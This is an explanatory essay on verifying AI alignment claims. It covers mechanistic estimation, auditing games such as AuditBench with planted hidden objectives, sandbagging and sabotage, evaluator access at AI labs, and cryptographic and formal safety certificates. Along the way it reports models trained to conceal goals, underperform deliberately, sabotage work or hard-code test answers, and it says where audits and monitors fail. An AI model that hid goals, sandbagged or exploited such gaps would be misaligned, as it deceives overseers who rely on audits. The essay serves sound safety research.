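Critics of ARC's program accept the mathematics but doubt that results on random or tiny networks will ever be relevant to safety. A random network has no goals. It also has no learned structure to explain, so the White-Box Estimation Challenge tests estimators but not explanations. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) solved further problems in May, in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, but these have the same limitation because none involve learned parameters. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, gives the full plan almost no chance of success.

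ARC replies that it has to start somewhere. Hilton compares the program to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and training is the inductive step, which he expects to be much harder. As Winer describes the goal, ARC would watch a model's training, record each new piece of structure as it forms, and give this record to an estimator as advice. The estimator would then calculate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the model until that probability was acceptably low.

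Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The plan also lacks a mathematical definition of good behavior and a way to handle real-world inputs. Paul Christiano, who has returned to run ARC, calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. That is a reasonable defense of the research, but it gives a skeptic no reason yet to rely on a mechanistic estimate for a trained language model when the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo remains unsolved.

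Even a working version might be hard for outsiders to use. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no one can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone could do this to a network's weights, the weights alone would not be enough to analyze the network. ARC therefore wants to watch training, which usually only the developer can do.

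### Events too rare to sample

Mechanistic estimates would be most valuable for events that sampling is unlikely to find, but sampling can't check those estimates. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) described a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers might almost never produce an input that leads to that inference, but in 2032 nearly every input would. By the rule of three, showing that a failure is rarer than one in a trillion takes about 3 trillion trials without a failure.

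Squared error is also a poor measure for rare events. Suppose a failure happens once in a billion inputs. An estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling 100,000 inputs has an expected squared error of about 10⁻¹⁴, 10,000 times larger. So an estimator could "match sampling" without examining the network. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point with a lock that opens for only one combination.

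Hilton and a colleague therefore used an error measure better suited to tiny probabilities when they tested several methods on small language models. They counted it as a "catastrophe" when the model's top choice for the next word was a particular unlikely word. Each method had enough computation for about 100,000 runs of the model. The researchers drew a billion samples to get the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Methods that used the model's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than methods that searched for inputs likely to trigger the event and then corrected their estimates for the bias from that search.

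That check worked because it is practical to run a tiny model a billion times. For rarer events, a tester could build a network whose failure rate is known in advance. For example, a network that misbehaves only when 40 random input bits match a stored pattern will do so about once in a trillion inputs. An estimator that gave the right rate would have detected a failure that sampling would almost certainly miss. But a trigger designed by a person may be much easier to find than one that arose in training.

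## Testing auditing methods on models with planted behaviors

Researchers use auditing games to measure how often an audit finds a real fault. One team trains a behavior into a model, and another looks for it without knowing what it is. Anyone can then compare the second team's answer with what the first team planted. Audits of new models can't be checked this way, because nobody already knows what faults those models have.

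### Games with and without clean models

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the auditing game that much later work builds on. They trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One belief, quoted in *Diff Mining* (2026), was that reward models give higher scores to Spanish answers that contain a color word. They also trained the model to give answers it believed reward models would score highly, and to hide this objective.

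*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that examined the model found the objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the model's training data, and the one team without them failed. An outside auditor of a commercial model will usually lack them too.

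A blinded drug trial works in a similar way. Neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug, so their hopes can't affect the results. But a trial also has a control group that gets a placebo. The game run by Marks and colleagues had no equivalent, because all four teams examined a model with a hidden objective. Their success shows that auditors can find a hidden objective, but not how often they would report one in a model that had none.

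*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added the missing controls. Its main game, run at the UK AI Security Institute, used two sandbaggers, which underperformed on some tests of ability, and three harmless models. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a password, which showed that it had been holding back. The team that made the models could also give them harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A referee judged the game, and to win, the auditors had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% chance of sandbagging and each harmless model at most a 50% chance.

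The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly in 160 person-hours. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer brought every sandbagger up to its full ability, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

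Anthropic's auditors did better in an easier game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two versions without this training. An automated auditor tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits then read the reports and the most suspicious transcripts, and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

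The automated auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence went unnoticed among thousands of transcripts.

Finding three saboteurs out of three is also weaker evidence than it sounds. An auditor who detects such models only 37% of the time would still find all three in about 5% of games (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). These saboteurs also were not trained to hide what they did.

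### AuditBench

Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible. Anthropic therefore gave the Marks game to AI investigators, which can start over any number of times. A single investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many investigators found it in 42%.

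AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, contains 56 models instead of one. Some of the 14 planted behaviors show up in most conversations, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

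The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by training some models on example conversations that show the behavior and others on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to admit to its behavior, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. In a blog post about the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this second round of training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

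The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It is told that the target has a planted behavior but not which one. It can chat with the target and, in most settings, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes up to ten guesses, and another AI model judges whether any of them describes the planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model in each of 13 settings, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

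The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool has the target continue plain text outside the usual chat format, where a model trained not to reveal something as an assistant may still reveal it. A second AI model writes many different openings for the target to continue. Without this second model, the investigator had to write the openings itself and did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of those runs, it never used the tool.

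Interpretability tools helped on some models and hurt on others. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones. The worst tool, which shifts a model's internal numbers in a direction associated with honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on them.

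A single tool can greatly change how often the investigator finds a particular behavior. One of the document-trained models expresses skepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up. The investigator found this in 1 run out of 16 with chat alone, and in 8 out of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which picked out features related to AI governance. With the automated text-completion tool, which doesn't look inside the model, the investigator found it in 15 out of 16.

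Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that did well alone often failed to help the investigator, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, when given impossible programming problems, another model writes code that just returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder surfaced a strong hint, a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Showing that a tool can reveal a behavior is therefore poor evidence that an audit using the tool will find it, so a skeptic should ask for the success rate of the whole audit.

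### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose developers audit 1,000 new models, of which 100 have a hidden behavior. An audit with a 58% detection rate catches 58 of these and misses 42. If it never raises a false alarm, it also passes the 900 clean models. Of the 942 models that pass, 42 have a hidden behavior, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to about 4.5%.

If p is the chance before the audit that a model has a hidden behavior, and d is the audit's detection rate, the chance after a clean result is p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p). Lowering that chance from 10% to 1% takes a detection rate of about 91%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 99%. The 10% is an assumption, since nobody knows how common hidden behaviors are.

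The detection rate also depends on how the behavior was trained into the model. On models that learned it from documents, AuditBench's best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs when the training against confession was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models that learned the behavior from conversations.

| Models and method | Detection rate | Chance of a hidden behavior after a clean audit (10% before) |
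| --- | --- | --- |
| All models, chat alone | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Document-trained models, best tool | about 85% | 1.7% |
| Conversation-trained models, best tool | about 31% | 7.1% |

A developer with a new model doesn't know which row applies, or whether any of them does.

Repeating an audit helps less than it would if the runs were independent, because runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together. Sixteen independent runs would all miss a behavior about once in a million times. With chat alone, however, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. In the extreme case, an audit would always find 58 of the 100 hidden behaviors and never find the other 42, so the chance would stay at 4.5% however often the audit was repeated.

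A different method can help more. When the investigator could read the results of Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in many scenarios, it found the deferring habit in 41 of 64 runs but the concern for animals in only 37.

The calculation also assumes no false alarms. AuditBench doesn't test this, because all 56 models have a planted behavior. Suppose the audit wrongly flags 20% of clean models. It then passes 720 of them instead of 900, so the chance that a model that passes has a hidden behavior rises only slightly, to 5.5%. But the audit also flags 238 models, and only 58 of those, or 24%, have a hidden behavior. Developers who keep getting false alarms may stop taking the audit's warnings seriously.

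### Generous scoring and leaked answers

The 58% may be too high, because the investigator gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. A program that examined nothing and always listed flattery, deference, self-promotion and seven other common chatbot faults would match three of the 14 behaviors, for a score of about 21%. In a real audit, people would have to investigate all ten guesses because they wouldn't know which was right. The AI judge might also accept a guess that is only roughly right. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses the AuditBench investigator but requires the final report to name the exact planted preference, such as owls or Fanta.

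Because the same rules apply to every tool, this leniency matters less for comparing tools, which is AuditBench's main purpose, than for the clean-audit calculation, which needs the detection rate itself. The scoring can also be too harsh, because an investigator gets no credit for correctly reporting a fault that Llama has but nobody planted.

An AI investigator trained after the AuditBench behaviors were published may have read about them, just as Claude already knew the published account of the indirect-object circuit. Even before a test is published, developers can fit their methods to it. Anthropic used the Marks game both to develop its investigator and to test it, and acknowledges that this may make the results unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues compared their tools on 56 models, 12 of which they had already used to tune the tools.

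However, the same openness lets a skeptic run a better test. Sheshadri and colleagues have released the models, the training data, the investigator and the software for making more models. A skeptic who suspects that an investigator has seen the answers can plant a new behavior, keep it secret, and check whether the investigator finds it. This test doesn't require the skeptic to trust anyone else's record of what was planted.

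A skeptic may also want to check that the benchmark's models actually show their planted behaviors, because failing to find a behavior that a model hardly shows is little evidence about the investigator's ability. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) first checked how clearly smaller versions of the AuditBench models showed their planted behaviors, using preregistered criteria, and kept seven of the models.

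### Planted and natural behaviors

All these tests rely on planted behaviors resembling ones that arise by themselves. They may not, because researchers usually plant a behavior by training on a narrow set of examples, which leaves traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal numbers of 33 such models with those of the original models. The differences clearly revealed what the training was about, and the researchers think these signals are stronger than those realistic training would leave.

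*Diff Mining* describes a similar comparison for a replica of the Marks model, using the scores a model assigns to possible next words. The comparison found words related to at least a third of the 52 false beliefs, even though the replica had been trained to hide them. But the auditor of a new commercial model often has no clean version to compare it with.

Narrowly trained models also contradict themselves more. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) measures how many different positions a model takes when it answers the same question repeatedly. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took about 1.06 positions per question on average. Narrow training multiplied this number by about 1.1 to 2.3, though the two least consistent models had also lost some of their general ability.

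How much the traces help an auditor depends on how the researchers planted the behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant three harmless behaviors, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each behavior appeared about equally often under every method. They then tried to identify the behaviors with activation oracles, AI models trained to answer questions about another model's internal numbers.

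This worked 41.1% of the time on average. One of the seven methods blends the behavior into the data for an ordinary stage of a model's training, which is closer to how a natural behavior might arise. The success rate for models made that way was only 10.8%. It was 16.3% for models that had learned a behavior by imitating the answers of another model that had it. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in unrelated training data to make planted models more realistic, but in these experiments that did not consistently make the behaviors harder to find.

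Planting can also make a behavior harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some published models with planted behaviors had lost part of their ability to hold a normal conversation. One interpretability tool tended to work better on those that had stayed closer to the original model. Success rates on planted models could therefore be too low for some tools and too high for others. Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest averaging a planted model's weights with those of the original, which keeps more of its normal behavior.

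In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues provided the most direct evidence on natural behaviors by studying faults that nobody had planted. For example, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". An experiment like this establishes a fact about a natural behavior, and anyone with the model can repeat it.

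Karvonen and colleagues then had an AI model predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the behavior. They let it use one of three kinds of interpretability tool, all of which had helped in earlier games with planted behaviors. None of the tools improved its predictions.

The researchers' explanation is that narrow training often leaves a topic unrelated to the current conversation in a model's internal numbers, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural fault, however, is usually something in the conversation itself, such as a parameter's name. The tools nearly always detected both the cause and the fault, but rarely the connection between them. One tool's output stated the connection explicitly for only 0.6% of the changes that made a difference.

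This is a serious problem for applying the results of auditing games to real models, but predicting the effect of a known change is a different task from searching for an unknown behavior. The predictor could read the model's internal numbers but not alter them. Most of these faults also seem to be ordinary mistakes, and a hidden goal might leave stronger traces.

Later work gives some support to defenders of planted models. Kane and colleagues briefly train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior, letting only a small share of its adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behavior in hidden form should need fewer changes than a clean model to show it openly. The method distinguished planted models, including the seven from AuditBench, from clean ones.

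It also worked on a natural behavior of Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger these false claims, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on all three behaviors, changing 5% of the adjustable weights. For the false claims, the model reached 64% of the score it got when all those weights could change, compared with 0% for the other two behaviors.

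So at least one method has worked on both planted and natural behaviors. But it requires an auditor to already suspect the right behavior, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

An auditing game can show how well a method works on a known set of models that particular researchers made in particular ways. Outsiders can check that result well, since anyone who reruns AuditBench with the same investigator and the best tool should get a success rate of about 58%. To apply the figure to a new model, a developer has to argue that any hidden behavior in it would be about as easy to find as the planted ones. Nobody can test that argument for hidden goals yet, because the test would require models known to have developed such goals without anyone planting them.

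## Claims about models that outsiders cannot inspect

AuditBench's results are easy to check because its models are public, but the developers of the strongest commercial models keep the weights private, along with much of the evidence about how those models behave.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no points for disclosing its main sources of public training data, because OpenAI named none. OpenAI has released data and code for testing whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing, but some of those tests use private or restricted data. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of deception and sabotage in GPT-5.6 Sol that compared the model with its pre-release checkpoints, which are copies saved before it was finished. A customer with access to Sol can't repeat that comparison. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"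 section* notes that this section of Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, which the risk report only summarized.

### What rerunning one finding would take

A good example is Anthropic's finding about test awareness in Mythos 5.2, which rests on the 43% of transcripts that a judge model scored at least 6 out of 10. To check it, a skeptic would need:

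1. the transcripts, and the rule by which Anthropic selected them
2. Mythos's weights, or a record of its internal numbers during those tests
3. the interpretability tools fitted to Mythos
4. the instructions and notes of the investigator that reviewed the transcripts
5. the judge model and its scoring guide
6. some transcripts for which the right answer is already known

Someone who pays to use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model, can write new scenarios and read the answers. That doesn't help much, because the finding is about what the answers leave out.

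Known cases matter because the estimate depends heavily on the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge gives 6 or more to 90% of transcripts in which Mythos acted on a suspicion of being tested, and to 30% of those in which it did not. The true share would then be (43 − 30)/(90 − 30), or about 22%. If the 30% were instead 5%, the true share would be about 45%. Anthropic could publish its judge's error rates, scoring guide and many of the transcripts without releasing any weights.

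### Evaluators inside the company

A developer can also let a few outsiders see what it won't publish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams in October 2026. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

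Other evaluators get less than METR does. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports.

METR had commented on redactions earlier, in its March review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, where it counted five (METR, 2026). It thought that disclosing any of them would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about some of the information in one. It also pointed out that one passage labeled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. Readers can't verify any of this, but they learn that someone without Anthropic's interests has read the missing passages.

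OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements OpenAI signed with four organizations in November are narrower. The table is based on the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; restricted conversations with staff |
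| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using interpretability tools | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. According to its own announcement, OpenAI can also request delays in publication. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, which gives OpenAI close to a veto over facts that only employees know. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a safety test. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no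 record of it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Thezvi's most serious complaint is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

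Even with generous access, outside investigators can have more material than they can review themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days investigating on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them admitting that they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

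An embedded evaluator's report establishes that particular people drew a certain conclusion from certain evidence. The reader has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, though the companies still choose who reviews them. Reports of faults deserve more confidence than reports of no faults. METR lists two three-week exercises this year, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders attacked the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Both found new vulnerabilities. The company can test a reported vulnerability itself and has good reason to object if it isn't real, but nobody can run such a test on a report that a model has no hidden goals.

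### Proving a score without showing the model

Cryptography can let outsiders check a model's score without taking anyone's word for it. In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues described how a developer could prove a model's benchmark result while keeping its weights secret. The method combines a commitment, which ties the developer to one model, with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret numbers behind it.

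1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can in practice find a second file with the same string, so the developer can't swap models later.
2. The developer runs the benchmark and writes out the whole calculation as equations. For a unit with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 4, one equation is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. The questions and final answers are public, while the weights and everything in between stay secret. Further equations state that the secret weights produce the published hash.
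3. Software encodes all these numbers in polynomials, in such a way that every equation holds only if two particular polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so comparing them at one random point nearly always exposes a false calculation. With a degree of 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) and 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, a false one would survive about once in 2²¹⁴ attempts. Random masking keeps the comparison from revealing the weights.

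The resulting certificate proves that the model with this hash gave these answers and therefore got this score. It doesn't prove that the score measures alignment. A developer could train a model on the test questions and then produce a valid proof that it got them all right, or commit to twenty models and publish the proof for only the best one. The certificate also doesn't show that customers are using the committed model, which would require a proof with every answer.

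The same technique could in principle prove that a tool was run correctly on Mythos's internal numbers, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about the judge's error rate.

The main practical obstacle is the time needed to generate proofs. South and colleagues demonstrated their method on small models. Also in 2024, zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model, while running such a model without a proof takes less than a second. At 15 minutes per question, a 10,000-question benchmark would take 104 days on the same hardware. Frontier models are larger and produce far longer transcripts, so proofs for them would take even longer.

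Spot checks would take less time than proving every answer. The developer would first commit to all 10,000 answers, and a skeptic would then pick 100 at random for the developer to prove, which would take 25 hours. A developer who had faked 3% of the answers would have about a 5% chance of escaping detection (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Attested hardware is much faster. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip then uses a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement of which program ran and what it produced. A developer can load its weights and an auditor can load a private benchmark without either seeing the other's material. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 this way.

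A signed statement supports the same claim as a zero-knowledge proof, but the skeptic must also trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's physical security. In October 2025 researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the signing keys from Intel and AMD processors. Anyone with such a key can sign a false result. This attack is a more serious worry for alignment tests, where the developer usually owns the server and wants the model to pass, than for cloud customers, who may reasonably consider it far-fetched. A skeptic should ask for the test to be run outside the developer's premises.

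### Repeating the finding on an open model

Outsiders can also look for the same phenomenon in a model they can download. In 2025 Jord Nguyen and colleagues trained simple probes on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B and found that the probes could distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Anyone can repeat this experiment, try other prompts, and compare the results with those from random networks, as was done in the check that exposed misleading probes of BERT.

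Evidence of a similar distinction inside Llama, a weaker model, makes Anthropic's finding more plausible, but it doesn't show whether the figure for Mythos is 43% or 4%. A failure to find the effect in Llama would be just as hard to interpret, because Mythos may have learned to recognize tests that Llama can't.

Open models are more useful than zero-knowledge proofs for checking the method. If Anthropic published its investigator and judge in a form that works on Llama, outsiders could plant test awareness in some copies but not others, then count the judge's mistakes. A zero-knowledge proof can't show how often the judge is wrong. Outsiders would still have to assume that the judge makes the same mistakes on Mythos.

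### A discovery kept secret

A recent case in cryptography shows what a private check can establish. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government first. Two days before the announcement, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters about a new and "valid" discovery concerning algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

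People had good reasons to believe him. The NCSC had not made the discovery itself, and it is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which has its own cryptographers. Two rival companies reported weaknesses, and both brought their own switch to newer cryptography forward by years, to the first half of 2027, which would be an expensive way to support a false story. Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data* quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal".

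However, these sources are not fully independent. The Record reported that the US had briefed the British agency, and the NCSC's December 3 statement doesn't explain how anyone checked the findings.

Some kinds of claim are also easier to check than others, and experts can often check an attack on cryptography conclusively. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify against a weaker version of the scheme, since anyone can run the code for a few hours and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack is harder to check this way because it only shortens a very long calculation.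 A Lean proof can help, but experts still have to judge whether the theorem correctly expresses the claim.

A lab with a practical attack could convince the public without revealing its method. A skeptic would create a pair of keys, publish one, and keep the other secret. If the lab sent back a message signed with the secret key, it would have shown that it can break the scheme. The joint statement includes no such demonstration, and one may not be possible if the weaknesses make an attack somewhat easier but still impractical.

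Without a public certificate, outsiders can't work out how serious the weaknesses are. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* compares two US government statements. The National Security Agency, writing alone, called the threat significant, but in a joint statement with two other government bodies it said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". A security executive suggested that the statements address different questions, since an enemy can store encrypted messages now and read them years later. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it against the findings. Many of the most compact zero-knowledge proofs rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which the newer standards are meant to replace, and their users can't tell whether the weaknesses affect them.

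Anthropic published four other cryptography papers that same week, about theoretical quantum attacks on the newer standards. Outside experts could read them and judge the attacks for themselves. IBM's Vadim Lyubashevsky says in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs, and cryptographers who disagree can redo the estimate.

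The NCSC could in principle have confirmed the secret discovery by running an attack or following a proof. METR's six staff at Anthropic have no comparable test for a hidden goal. If they report finding none, readers have to trust that they are honest and that their search was good enough to find one. Only people who work for Anthropic or have its permission could repeat that search.

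## Whether an alignment claim could have a certificate

An alignment claim could have a certificate if four things were true:

1. Someone can state the property formally.
2. Skeptics accept that statement as what they care about.
3. A certificate exists, and someone can find it.
4. Checking it is feasible at the size of real models.

All four held for the Riemann hypothesis, but people dispute every one of them for alignment claims. Advocates of certificates have mostly responded by changing which claim they want to certify.

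### Certifying actions instead of models

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that building AI that provably meets its requirements is the only way to guarantee control over systems as capable as people. Under their plan, even an AI that nobody can interpret could be required to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. A simple program, the gatekeeper, would check the proof and block the action if the check failed.

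*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a general design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The verifier may also prove an upper limit on the chance of failure. The paper rates verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard set of tests at level 2 and strong guarantees starting at level 8.

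Suppose an AI controls the outlet of a water tank that contains 60 units and overflows above 100. The world model gives only an upper limit on the inflow, 5 units an hour. The AI proposes to keep the outlet closed for six hours. The tank can gain at most 30 units and reach 90, so the gatekeeper allows it. Keeping the outlet closed for nine hours could bring the tank to 105, so the gatekeeper would refuse, even if the real inflow were only 2 units an hour and the tank would not overflow. The proof takes one multiplication and one addition, and it holds whatever the AI's goals are. But if a storm brings 12 units an hour, the tank overflows within the approved six hours, because the proof is valid but relies on a limit that was wrong.

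### Modeling the world

Most of the argument over Guaranteed Safe AI is about whether the physical world can be modeled well enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody has an adequate model of it for the threats that matter most. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail because of its own bugs, but this didn't show that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would only cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

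Proofs about biology are much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dickson replies that the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do to a person is to simulate the virus and the person. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

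Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, answers Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a guarantee needs a model that is never wrong, but the model doesn't have to be exact. The limit on the tank's inflow is a model of this kind. For a virus, Ammann would examine every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing could let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

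The calculation would be far smaller than simulating a body, but it assumes that biologists know every way in and can calculate every pairing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, doubts both. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he describes such proposals as wildly beyond the state of the art and notes that about 40% of human RNA is still unexplained. Dickson adds that DNA can do harm without being part of a virus, for instance if someone inserts it directly into a cell.

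In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro proposes a solution that avoids the biology. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. Engineers could plausibly prove that, at least for a particular class of attacks, but people would still have to trust the board's list.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that a model can allow for its own errors. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in practice with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand-step plan, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. However, nobody can prove the value of ε. It has to come from observation, so Fetzer's objection still applies.

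They also argue that an AI capable of carrying out complex, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a gatekeeper has to be right about every plan it approves, whereas a planner only has to be right about the one it chooses. Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in theirs the assumptions are written down where others can challenge them. Even so, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which includes guaranteed safety among its priorities, acknowledges that such models "remain challenging to construct".

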